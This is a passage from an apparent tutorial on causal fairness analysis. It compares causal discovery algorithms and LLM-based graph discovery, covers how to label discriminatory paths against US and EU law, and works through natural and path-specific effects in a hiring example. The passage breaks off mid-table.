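When it does, PC removes the edge between sex and test score and records the rating as the variable that separates them. Experience still has edges to both sex and test score but was not recorded as separating them, so step 4 makes it a collider, with an arrow from test score to experience. Step 5 then adds an arrow from rating to experience, because the opposite direction would force a new collider at the rating. In the finished graph, the test score and the rating cause the years of experience that applicants had before they applied.

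Anyone at the company would notice those arrows. The missing edge is easier to overlook and does more harm, because it implies that the test treats women and men with equal experience alike, when it actually gives women 4 points fewer.

The analyst can prevent the absurd directions by telling the software which variables come first in time. All six of the R and Python packages that Averin and colleagues compared accept this background knowledge for PC. But the graph may still lack the missing edge, and the error is harder to notice because the graph now looks plausible.

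### FCI, GES and LiNGAM

Other algorithms replace one or more of PC's assumptions. The table follows the comparison by Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*.

| Algorithm | Basis | Hidden common causes | Faithfulness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | independence tests | assumes none | needed | some edges undirected |
| FCI | PC's tests and further ones | allowed | needed | some ends of edges left open |
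| GES | a score for the whole graph | assumes none | needed | some edges undirected |
| LiNGAM | the shape of the noise | assumes none | not needed | every edge directed |

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) can draw a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, and it puts a circle at the end of an edge where the tests don't settle whether there is an arrowhead. GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) starts without edges and keeps adding the one that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. It then deletes edges as long as that improves the score.

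LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model) requires linear relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve. Suppose X causes Y. If an analyst predicts Y from X with a straight line, the errors are independent of X, but if the analyst predicts X from Y, the errors depend on Y. The analyst can use this difference to infer the causal direction. With bell-curve noise, the errors are independent of the predictor in both cases, so this test cannot identify the direction.

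In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 100,000 artificial records from a known graph of six variables. With bell-curve noise, PC, FCI and GES all directed four edges correctly and left the other three undirected, while LiNGAM directed every edge but got the graph wrong. With uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered the true graph. A fully directed graph therefore doesn't show that the algorithm had more evidence about direction.

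### What the choice of algorithm does to a fairness result

Binkytė and colleagues also ran PC, FCI and GES on records of defendants in Broward County, with violent reoffending within two years as the outcome. PC and FCI drew a direct edge from race to reoffending, but GES did not. PC left the edges between race and age and between race and sex undirected, so the researchers calculated the effects for each direction that PC's output allowed.

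With both arrows pointing away from race, the effect through age and sex disadvantaged non-White defendants by 9.6 percentage points. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed this to a 6.4-point advantage. The two graphs imply the same independences, so no test could distinguish them. The researchers found similar instability in the Adult data, a census dataset on income.

A more recent study adds an expert's graph for comparison. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. A domain expert helped them draw a graph of the 13 variables, with links between 27 of the 78 pairs. They then measured each algorithm's recall, the share of these links it found, ignoring direction.

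| Algorithm | Expert's links found | Other links drawn | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 | 0.26 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 | 0.26 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 10 | 3 | 0.37 |

Even the best algorithm missed 17 of the 27 links. With only 299 patients, tests will miss many weak dependences. LiNGAM's lead is also hard to interpret, because the data include yes-or-no variables such as diabetes and smoking. Binkytė and colleagues did not run LiNGAM on their real datasets for the same reason.

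The researchers calculated effects for two of the graphs. The direct effect of sex on death was -6.88% with the expert's graph and +3.17% with FCI's. The indirect effect also changed sign, from -4.48% to +5.03%. These reversals are weak evidence, because the standard deviations with the expert's graph were over 39% and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero.

The change in the variables' roles is more informative. With FCI's graph, every former mediator became a confounder, except ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat). A person can challenge this change without statistics, since sex plausibly influences whether someone smokes.

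The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either. The researchers drew it from one person's knowledge and the medical literature, after the data had been collected. It also contains cycles, which a causal graph cannot have and the algorithms cannot reproduce. Some of the missing links may be the expert's mistakes.

### Asking a language model

A language model can propose arrows without seeing any data. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, compared three ways of asking:

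- Pair by pair: the model is given two variables and chooses whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither.
- Node by node: the model first names the variables that nothing else on the list causes. It then says what each of these affects, and continues outwards from there.
- Whole graphs: the model proposes three complete graphs, and a fixed formula selects the best two. The model merges these, using only arrows that appear in at least one of them, and then edits the result. Ordinary code removes any cycles.

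The third method is the researchers' own. They ran each method five times on a graph of Alzheimer's disease (11 variables, 19 arrows) and five times on a graph of heart disease in newborns (20 variables, 25 arrows). The F1 score in the table combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1.

The last column concerns whether sex affects the score on a cognition test in the Alzheimer's graph. In the reference graph, sex has an effect of -0.572, which acts only through brain volume. The researchers used 100 data records to estimate the effect from each proposed graph, and compared the result (negative, positive or no effect) with the reference.

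| Way of asking | F1, Alzheimer's | F1, newborns | Requests, Alzheimer's | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 0.59 | 0.22 | 55 | 4 of 5 |
| Node by node | 0.65 | 0.13 | at most 12 | 3 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3 | 5 of 5 |

The whole-graph method produced the best structure on average for both graphs, though its lead over node-by-node questioning on the Alzheimer's graph could be due to chance. It still gave the wrong fairness verdict every time. The three methods together gave the wrong verdict in 12 of 15 runs.

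The methods failed in different ways. In four of its five runs, the whole-graph method left sex with no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. Pair-by-pair questioning added a false direct arrow from sex to the cognition score in four runs, and one of its graphs gave an effect with the wrong sign. An auditor can see at a glance that a sensitive attribute has no arrows, but can't tell a false arrow from a correct one just by looking at the graph.

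In the logs, all of the model's first proposals had at least one arrow from sex to another variable, and four of the five merged graphs still did. When then prompted to remove weakly justified arrows, the model deleted every arrow from sex in three of those four runs. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume counts as one missing arrow out of 19 in the structural score, but it removes the entire effect from the fairness analysis.

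This is one pathway in one graph, with simulated data. Nagesh and colleagues used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even then, and did not test stronger ones. A newer model might well identify the effect of sex on brain volume. But part of the failure came from the instruction to prune, and a better model could make the same error by following it. The researchers suggest a rule that retains arrows leading out of a sensitive attribute unless the model gives a reason to delete them.

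Data-driven algorithms did no better on this pathway. Given the same 100 records, only one of the four, GES, kept the true path. It produced the right result by accident, because the effects of the nine routes it found from sex to the cognition score partly cancelled out.

### Choosing the questions with data

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, combine a language model with statistics. Active learning means that the software chooses its next question according to how informative the answer is likely to be. Their program gives each pair of variables a score:

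$$S = w_1\,\frac{I + r}{2} + w_2\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}} + w_3\,\frac{1.5}{1+q}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the two variables, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, and $r$ is their partial correlation. The term $c$ is GPT-4's confidence in its previous answer about the pair, $q$ is the number of times the program has already asked about it, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. The program takes the pair with the highest score and asks GPT-4 whether the first variable causes the second. If the answer is yes, the program adds the arrow unless this would create a cycle. It stops after a set number of questions or when the remaining scores are too low.

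On the Adult data, this produced one direct path from a sensitive attribute to income and no indirect ones. The total effect was 0.008, compared with 0.39 for the graphs from PC and from pair-by-pair questioning. Zanna and Sano acknowledge that their graph misses race. This may be partly due to the formula. Pairs that the program has not yet asked about all have the same $q$ and no previous answer, so only the statistical term distinguishes them, and the program may never reach a pair with a weak association.

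Nobody knows the true graph for the Adult data, so for a follow-up, *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), Zanna and Sano drew a graph of 28 arrows over the same variables and generated artificial data from it. In this graph, sex and race had direct arrows to income, but age did not. Their method found both direct arrows and added no false one. PC and GES missed both. The simpler language-model methods found both but also drew a direct arrow from age to income.

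This is a better result, with two reservations. Zanna and Sano reported the settings that performed best, which a company could not identify without a true graph to compare against. They also based the benchmark's graph on earlier fairness research, so a model could score well by repeating common beliefs about sex, race and income. They warn that a model's answers may reflect stereotypes, but this benchmark could not detect a stereotype that matched its graph.

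### What a person has to check

Arrows that point in impossible directions are the easiest errors to find. An independence test does not rule out an arrow from marital status to sex. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran GES on the Adult data, and it left the edge between gender and occupation undirected. They accept both directions, interpreting an arrow from occupation to gender as jobs shaping how society perceives gender. But the dataset records each person's sex, which their job does not change, so an auditor should forbid that arrow.

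The choice of graph changed the results when Monjezi and colleagues generated data from both versions and trained models with various features left out. Leaving out features often widened the gap between women's and men's true positive rates when gender influenced occupation, but narrowed it every time when the arrow was reversed.

Someone who knows the subject also has to justify each missing arrow out of the sensitive attribute, as in a hand-drawn graph. Several PC packages log their tests, so the analyst can see why an edge disappeared. In the hiring example, the log would show that PC removed the edge between sex and test score after a test that held the rating fixed. The rating comes after both, and holding a later variable fixed can hide a real dependence. The analyst should instead compare women and men with the same experience, which would reveal the 4-point gap on the test.

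An edge can also come from selection, as in the care-home example. Heinze-Deml and colleagues use the term selection variable for an unmeasured variable that determines who is included in the data. Suppose the second company kept records only of applicants with high ratings. The women among them would tend to have more experience than the men, because they needed it to make up for lower test scores. PC would draw an edge between sex and experience, although the two are independent among all applicants. FCI allows for selection, but someone still has to find out how the company kept its records.

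The Broward County data may have the same problem, because they cover only defendants. Race causes neither age nor sex, so both should be confounders. PC's and GES's results are inconsistent with this, because arrows from age and sex into race would make race a collider. Only FCI's graph is consistent with it, and Binkytė and colleagues used that graph to estimate the total effect of race on reoffending at 5.0 percentage points, compared with a highest estimate of 12.5 from PC's graph.

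## Deciding which paths are unfair

The company now has to judge the four paths by which sex reaches the rating:

- $A \to Y$: raters give a woman a lower rating than a man with the same experience and test score.
- $A \to M \to Y$: women have less experience, and raters reward experience.
- $A \to M \to T \to Y$: women have less experience, experience raises test scores, and raters reward test scores.
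- $A \to T \to Y$: women score lower on the test than men with the same experience, and raters reward test scores.

Few people would defend the first path. The other three are open to argument, and more data on the applicants will not end it.

### Why data cannot make the judgement

Two companies could have identical graphs, equations and records, but different reasons why women have two years less experience than men. At the first, the company's old trainee scheme took mostly men. At the second, women tend to enter the occupation later, after a different career. Many people would object more to the use of experience at the first company, even though every number an analyst could compute is the same for both. Adding the trainee scheme to the graph would distinguish the companies, but someone would still have to judge whether the path through it is unfair.

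Zanna and colleagues separate doubts about the graph, such as a possible hidden confounder, from disagreement over whether a path is legitimate. Better data can reduce the doubts, but people who accept the same graph may still disagree about a path. One may see employment history as a legitimate mediator, while another may see it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage.

If a variable predicts job performance, a company still has to decide how much disadvantage to women its usefulness can justify. Regoli and colleagues point out that if every predictive variable were legitimate, however much it depended on sex, hardly anything would count as indirect discrimination.

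### Labels on variables, and two defaults

Kilbertus and colleagues label some variables as resolving variables or proxies, and describe two defaults for judging paths. A sceptic rejects every path from $A$ to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone taking the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If no variables are labelled, the sceptical default rules out all four of the company's paths and the benevolent default allows them all.

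The argument for the benevolent view is that a sensitive attribute may influence many features in complicated ways, and ruling out all but a few of those features can be too restrictive. Under the sceptic's default, the company must justify each path it wants to keep, whereas the benevolent default allows a path unless someone objects to it. A company that audits itself should start from the sceptic's default, because under the benevolent one any path that nobody has examined counts as fair.

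Two special cases of the sceptic's default resemble older fairness criteria. If there are no resolving variables, no path may lead from $A$ to the prediction, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. Allowing the actual outcome as the only resolving variable gives a counterpart of equalized odds. Neither counterpart requires statistical independence, because a confounder can still leave the prediction associated with $A$.

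The benevolent default has a gap because it accepts the path $A \to Y$, which passes through no other variable and so cannot contain a proxy. The company can close this gap by adding a node for what the raters see, such as the entry for sex on the application form, and labelling that node a proxy.

### Labels on arrows and on whole paths

Chiappa and Gillam label arrows instead. Their main example has the same arrows as the hiring graph plus a confounder, and they mark $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ as unfair. The arrows out of $M$ carry unfairness only because $A \to M$ is unfair. The test score therefore contains an unfair part, which comes through experience, and a fair part, which comes directly from $A$.

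Suppose one manager at the company labels $T$ a resolving variable and another marks the arrow $A \to M$ as unfair. The first has accepted the path $A \to M \to T \to Y$ and the second has rejected it, though they may think they agree because neither objects to the test itself. The first could argue that the test shows what an applicant can do now, and that the job requires this ability regardless of how she gained it. The second could reply that if women had less chance to gain experience, the disadvantage is still unfair when it shows up as a lower test score.

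Labelling whole paths avoids this kind of misunderstanding, but Kilbertus and colleagues call it tedious in practice. If every mediator can influence all the later ones, each new mediator doubles the number of paths, so ten mediators give 1,024. Arrow labels take less work but cannot express every judgement. With three such mediators, an analyst cannot use them to reject only the path through all three, because each of its arrows also belongs to a shorter path.

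A fourth way is to list the mediators that business necessity allows. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) does this for language models that write fictional profiles of people. A path is allowed if it contains at least one listed mediator. In the paper's example, a user wants the model to supply education, employment and salary for a person of a given sex and age. Listing only education allows sex to influence salary through education, whether or not the path then continues through employment. It does not allow the direct path from sex to salary or the path through employment alone.

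The table applies four possible labellings to the hiring graph.

| Path | $T$ is resolving | $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ are unfair | $M$ is a proxy | $M$ is a business necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A \to Y$ | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair |
| $A \to M \to Y$ | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair |
| $A \to M \to T \to Y$ | fair | unfair | unfair | fair |
| $A \to T \to Y$ | fair | fair | fair | unfair |

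No two columns match. The third accepts the direct path because of the gap in the benevolent default.

Some labellings also make the later calculations harder. Okanović and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an analyst can identify the effects along the allowed paths: if a listed variable has a direct cause that $A$ influences, the list must include that cause too. A list with only $M$ meets the condition, but a list with only $T$ does not, because $M$ is a cause of $T$. With only $T$ listed, the analyst has to let a woman's actual experience influence her test score while using the experience she would have had as a man for the other path to her rating. No record contains both values, so the analyst needs stronger assumptions, such as the structural equations in the hiring example.

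*PopResume* (2026), a study of résumé screening by AI models, sorts the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies. Since the two kinds may influence each other, there is no single way to separate their effects. The study measures the effect through qualifications twice, before and after changing the proxies, and averages the results. The average is usable, but it leaves open the managers' question about a path that runs through both kinds.

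### The legal counterparts

Anti-discrimination law makes similar distinctions. Plečko and Bareinboim match the US doctrine of disparate treatment to the direct effect. They match disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, to the other effects, except where business necessity justifies them. European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way.

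| Doctrine | Closest match in the hiring graph | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | $A \to Y$ | very limited |
| Disparate impact (US) | the three paths through $M$ or $T$ | the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | $A \to Y$ | very limited |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | the three paths through $M$ or $T$ | a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

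The US wording comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and the EU wording from a 2006 directive on the equal treatment of men and women at work. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, the test is similarly whether a practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act also allows an employer to justify direct discrimination based on age, but not on the other characteristics it protects.

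In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue under it themselves. The order also began a review of federal disparate-impact regulations, so a company needs up-to-date legal advice.

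#### Where the match breaks down

In a disparate-impact case, a court asks whether the employer's practice causes the disparity, while a causal graph shows whether the sensitive attribute does. Regoli and colleagues discuss Amazon's same-day delivery service in Boston, which at first excluded Roxbury, a central neighbourhood where 59% of residents were Black, but served all the areas around it. Amazon said it had not considered demographics. Regoli and colleagues treat race and neighbourhood as sharing an earlier cause, so the disadvantage is a spurious effect in their graph. Disparate impact, however, is concerned with neutral rules that have results like the exclusion of a mostly Black neighbourhood.

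The graph also doesn't show intent. If a firm picked neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers, that would be disparate treatment, even though race would influence the outcome through neighbourhood rather than along a direct arrow. If raters mark down graduates of women's colleges, the penalty is part of the direct effect until someone adds a node for college to the graph. It then becomes indirect, although the raters' conduct and the company's legal position are the same.

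Business necessity usually concerns a practice, such as using a test, rather than a path. A court would ask whether the test is job-related and might never ask why women have less experience. Calling $T$ a resolving variable therefore seems closer to the legal doctrine than calling the arrow $A \to M$ unfair. A company can still adopt the stricter standard as its own policy, but removing an indirect effect can itself count as disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than Black ones. The court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

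### Contested cases

#### Department choice at Berkeley

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes how researchers usually label the direct path from sex to admission unfair and the path through department fair. Chiappa and Gillam also accept the department path. A committee with few places must reject most applicants, and it doesn't control who applies. If it admitted women at a higher rate to make up for how the whole applicant pool chose departments, it would treat equally qualified men worse.

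On the other hand, the 1975 article said that socialisation steered women's choices, and a university decides how many places each department has. Regoli and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from the graph whether the path through department choice is unfair, and they suggest investigating why women applied to the more competitive departments.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the analyst specifies whose conduct they are examining. A committee can reasonably treat department as a resolving variable. The university as a whole has less reason to do so, because it could create more places in the fields that women choose.

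#### Career breaks

Suppose women at the hiring company have less experience mainly because more of them took time off to care for children. The best argument for treating the path $A \to M \to Y$ as fair is that experience makes people better at the job, and that a man who took the same break would lose the same points. Ignoring experience would also be unfair to applicants of either sex who have more of it.

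The best objection is that employers would be rewarding men for an unequal division of care. Zanna and colleagues warn that employment history may look like evidence of qualification when the data leave out unequal caregiving burdens and earlier discrimination in hiring. An applicant may have had little choice about who stayed at home if her partner earned more.

The graph has no node for career breaks, but this judgement may require one, because it helps to separate the break from the experience lost during it. If raters take points off for a gap in a CV and also reward years of experience, an applicant loses points twice for the same break. The defence based on skill applies to the lost experience, but it applies to the extra penalty for the gap only if the company can show that the break itself makes people worse at the job.

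#### Debt, income and paths that look innocent

Lenders face the same problem with the debt-to-income ratio. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) points out that common tools for explaining a model can show that the ratio matters a great deal for minority applicants, but not whether it is a legitimate sign of risk or a result of past inequality. It may well be both. A borrower whose debts are high relative to her income is more likely to default, whatever the reason, and a loan she cannot repay would harm her too. But if wage discrimination lowered her income, refusing the loan adds to the harm.

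*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that looking for objectionable paths is too permissive. Suppose members of a racial group earn less because their culture, which is part of their racial identity, leads them not to compete for high-paying jobs. Nothing is wrong with the path from race to income, yet it would be absurd to call a criminal trial fair if the verdict depended on income. This is a good objection to judging only the arrows that leave $A$. Someone who judges the whole path from race to verdict can reject it because income has no bearing on guilt, although that complaint would apply equally to poor defendants of any race. So even if women had freely chosen shorter careers, the hiring company would still need a reason to reward experience.

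### How far people agree

Researchers who survey people on this subject mostly ask whether it is fair to use a particular feature, without mentioning paths. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information that a risk-prediction tool uses for bail decisions. The table gives some of the answers from the 196 who were experienced online survey workers. For each question shown, the rest of this group were neutral.

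| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 people, a sample closer to the US population, agreed with each other even less.

Participants also rated each feature on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability and whether membership of a protected group can cause it. Their agreement on that last property was below 0.2 for every feature, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They therefore disagreed strongly about the arrows leading out of the sensitive attribute, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the graph before debating the moral questions.

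Yet a single statistical model could predict about 88% of participants' fairness judgements from their own ratings of the properties. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways and disagree mainly about the facts. This may be too optimistic, because someone who dislikes a feature may also be inclined to call it irrelevant. The model would then predict well even if people judged fairness first and rated the properties to match.

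Relevance was the most common reason in a pilot survey, given in 74% of responses. Regoli and colleagues report a similar result from Albach and Wright, who surveyed 2,157 online workers and found that people mostly took "relevant" to mean that a feature makes predictions more accurate. If so, a company that followed majority opinion would go back to accepting whatever predicts performance.

Judgements also depend on who is asked and what they know. According to *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), ratings varied with political leaning. On a seven-point scale, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile crimes more than two-thirds of a point less fair than those who had not. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, describes a study in which most people disliked the use of race and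 gender in pretrial decisions. Support rose substantially after the researchers explained that using them could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants judged algorithms slightly less fair when given explicit information about injustice in bail decisions.

A company could therefore get different answers from the same people by changing what it tells them. If it consults applicants about career breaks, it should tell them both why women have less experience and how much experience matters for the job.

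### Who should judge, and when

Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed published procedure in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, which studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their records. A named group chooses the labels. It includes domain experts, an institutional policy board, at least one representative of the people affected and, where there is one, a regulator or compliance lead. The group works from a dictionary that explains what each feature means and how it was measured. It records a reason for every label, hears appeals from individuals and auditors, and reviews the labels on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter.

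In this procedure, software ranks the features by how strongly they depend on the sensitive attribute, and the group sees the ranking before deciding which paths are unfair. The group must explain in writing any departure from the ranking. The ranking directs attention to the features most likely to carry an influence. It does not show how much of the gap runs through each feature. A company that wants to keep its current model would be more tempted to base its decision on that information.

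Showing the group those figures as well could save it from long arguments about paths that have almost no effect. But once managers know which path is the largest, they also know which label would cost the most to act on, and they may find reasons to call that path fair. To save time and still limit this bias, the company can have the group label the paths from the graph and the dictionary alone, and then show it the sizes. The group may change a label afterwards, but the log keeps the original label and the reason for the change.

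Suppose the hiring company asks a group made up of recruiters, a lawyer, the test's designer and two former applicants to decide which paths are unfair. They mark $A \to Y$ as unfair without much discussion. They also mark $A \to M$ as unfair, because the company ran the old trainee scheme, which favoured men. They accept $A \to T \to Y$ because the test consists of tasks from the job. One of the former applicants objects that nobody has explained why women score lower than men with the same experience. The group records her objection and asks the analyst to calculate the results twice, once treating this path as fair and once treating it as unfair.

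## Measuring how much of a gap runs along each path

In linear equations like the hiring company's, the effect of a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed this method, path analysis, in the 1920s.

| Path | Product of coefficients | Effect on women's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| $A \to Y$ | $-3$ | -3 |
| $A \to M \to Y$ | $-2 \times 1$ | -2 |
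| $A \to M \to T \to Y$ | $-2 \times 2 \times 0.5$ | -2 |
| $A \to T \to Y$ | $-4 \times 0.5$ | -2 |
| All four | | -9 |

An analyst who doesn't know the coefficients can estimate them with three linear regressions: experience on sex, test score on sex and experience, and rating on all three.

The two managers' judgements differ by 2 points. Labelling the test a resolving variable makes 5 of the 9 points unfair, while marking $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ as unfair makes 7 unfair. The company's group also counted 7 points as unfair, or 9 if it upholds the former applicant's objection to $A \to T \to Y$. People can also reach the same total while disagreeing about which effects are unfair. Someone who accepts only experience as a business necessity also gets 5 points, but 2 of them come from the test's own effect instead of from experience.

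Multiplying coefficients works only if each arrow has the same effect on everyone. It fails if raters give men more credit than women for a year of experience. It also fails for most yes-or-no decisions, because an extra year may change the outcome for a borderline applicant but not for a strong one.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl proposed definitions in 2001 that need no linear equations. Let $W$ stand for all the mediators together, and $W_0$ for the values they would have had if $A$ had been 0. Then $Y_{1,W_0}$ is the outcome if $A$ were 1 but the mediators kept the values they would have had under $A = 0$. This is a nested counterfactual, because it has one counterfactual inside another. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

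$$\text{NDE} = E[Y_{1,W_0}] - E[Y_0] \qquad \text{NIE} = E[Y_{0,W_1}] - E[Y_0]$$

where $E$ means the average over everyone. In the hiring example, $E[Y_0]$ is 65. If raters treated men as women but the men kept their experience and test scores, the average would be 62, so the direct effect is -3. If the men had women's experience and test scores but raters still treated them as men, the average would be $20 + 8 + 31 = 59$, so the indirect effect is -6.

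The two effects add up to the total of -9 because the equations are linear and have no interactions. In general they don't, and the analyst has to change the direct path first and the mediators second, or the other way round. The Berkeley data show how much this choice can matter. With department as the only mediator and no confounders, the four averages are:

| Admission rates used | Department choices used | Share admitted |
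|---|---|---|
| men's | men's | 44.52% |
| women's | men's | 51.62% |
| men's | women's | 30.25% |
| women's | women's | 30.35% |

Being a woman raises the chance of admission by 7.1 percentage points if applicants choose departments as the men did, but by only 0.1 points if they choose as the women did. The indirect effect is -21.3 points in the first case and -14.3 in the second, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the same gap of -14.2 points in both. Most of the difference between the two direct effects comes from department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. About 31% of the men applied there, but only 6% of the women.

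Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two splits, which here gives a direct effect of +3.6 and an indirect effect of -17.8. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice between the splits, but sometimes there is a reason to choose one. To find out how the committees treated the women who actually applied, an analyst should use the women's department choices, which give a direct effect of +0.1.

### The mediation formula

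Nobody can observe $Y_{1,W_0}$, because it requires the same person to be a woman for one purpose and a man for another. The mediation formula calculates its average from ordinary data. With $Z$ for the confounders,

$$E[Y_{1,W_0}] = \sum_{z,w} E[Y \mid A{=}1, z, w]\; P(w \mid A{=}0, z)\; P(z)$$

The Berkeley table applies this formula without $Z$. The first factor is women's admission rate in a department, and the second is the share of men who applied there. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, which runs roughly as follows.

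1. Divide people by their confounders $z$, and then by the value $w$ that their mediators would take under $A = 0$. Within each subgroup, $Y_{1,W_0}$ is simply $Y_{1,w}$, the outcome with $A$ set to 1 and the mediators set to $w$.
2. Assume that $Y_{1,w}$ is independent of $W_0$ among people with the same confounders. The average of $Y_{1,w}$ then depends only on $z$.
3. Assume that, given $z$, no hidden variable influences both the outcome and either the attribute or the mediators. The average of $Y_{1,w}$ then equals the average outcome of the people who really have $A = 1$ and mediators $w$.
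4. Assume that, given $z$, no hidden variable influences both the attribute and the mediators. The distribution of $W_0$ then equals the distribution of mediators among the people who really have $A = 0$.

The standard fairness model implies all three assumptions. The assumption in step 2 is the oddest because it relates what would happen to a person under $A = 1$ to what would happen to the same person under $A = 0$, so no experiment could test it directly. The formula also requires data on people with $A = 1$ for every combination of confounders and mediators that occurs under $A = 0$. If no woman in the records has more than 15 years of experience, we can't tell from the data how raters would treat a woman who does.

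### The effect along chosen paths

The company's group accepts one path through the test and rejects the other, so a single indirect effect is not enough. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes along chosen paths only. To calculate it, we trace the arrows backwards from $Y$. Each route that reaches $A$ is one complete path. We set $A$ to 1 at the end of the routes in the chosen set and to 0 at the end of the others, then calculate the values forwards along the arrows to $Y$.

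The hiring graph has four routes, so $A$ appears four times. With the noise terms at zero,

$$Y = 20 - 3a_1 + M(a_2) + 0.5\,T(a_3, M(a_4))$$

where $M(a) = 10 - 2a$ and $T(a,m) = 50 - 4a + 2m$. The value $a_1$ belongs to the direct path, $a_2$ to the path through experience alone, $a_3$ to the path through the test alone, and $a_4$ to the path through both. The group's labelling sets $a_3$ to 0 and the other three to 1. The rating is then $20 - 3 + 8 + 33 = 58$, which is 7 points below the men's 65. If the test is a resolving variable, $a_4$ is 0 as well, and the rating is $20 - 3 + 8 + 35 = 60$, or 5 points below.

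The second calculation uses two values for the same person's experience, 8 years in one place and 10 in the other. This is harmless here because the equations only add terms. If the rating instead depended on experience multiplied by test score, the answer would depend on whether people who would be unusually experienced as men would also be unusually experienced as women. We cannot learn this from data. If $U_M$ has a symmetric distribution, women's experience has the same distribution whether its equation is $8 + U_M$ or $8 - U_M$, but the two equations give opposite answers about individuals. The group's labelling avoids the problem because it uses 8 years in both places.

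### When a hidden common cause makes an effect unidentifiable

Even with the right graph, an effect may not be identifiable, usually because of a hidden common cause. In the hiring example, motivation could be one if it influenced both experience and the rating.

Suppose an applicant with one more year of experience than expected for her sex also gets $k$ extra points for reasons unrelated to the experience. Each row of the table describes a company with a different $k$. With the right constant in the rating equation, all three companies produce exactly the same data on sex, experience, test scores and ratings.

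| $k$ | $A \to Y$ | $A \to M \to Y$ | Both paths through $T$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | -2 | -4 | -9 |
| 1 | -5 | 0 | -4 | -9 |
| -1.5 | 0 | -5 | -4 | -9 |

In the second company, raters don't care about experience. Experienced applicants get better ratings because they are more motivated. A woman with 10 years of experience is further above the average for her sex than a man with 10 years, so she is probably more motivated than he is. Based on motivation alone, she should get 2 points more than him, but she gets 3 fewer, so the direct penalty is 5 points.

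In the third company, raters treat women and men alike. They add 2.5 points for each year of experience, but applicants with unusually long experience tend to be weaker in other ways, perhaps because earlier employers passed them over for promotion. A regression would still estimate a direct effect of -3, wrongly suggesting that the raters treat women and men differently.

The total of -9 is identifiable in every case, because nothing hidden connects sex to the other variables. So the company can know that women lose 9 points because of their sex without knowing how much of this the raters cause. An analyst can sometimes still calculate a range for an unidentifiable effect.

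### Splitting an observed gap into three parts

Natural effects divide the total effect of the attribute, but the observed gap may also contain a spurious part. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) use what they call the causal explanation formula to divide the whole gap.

To see how it works, add a confounder to the hiring example. Raters give 5 extra points to applicants from the company's home city. Half of the men but only 30% of the women live there, although sex did not influence where anyone lives. The gap is now 10 points. The formula goes from the men's average to the women's in three steps:

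| Group | Mean rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | 67.5 | |
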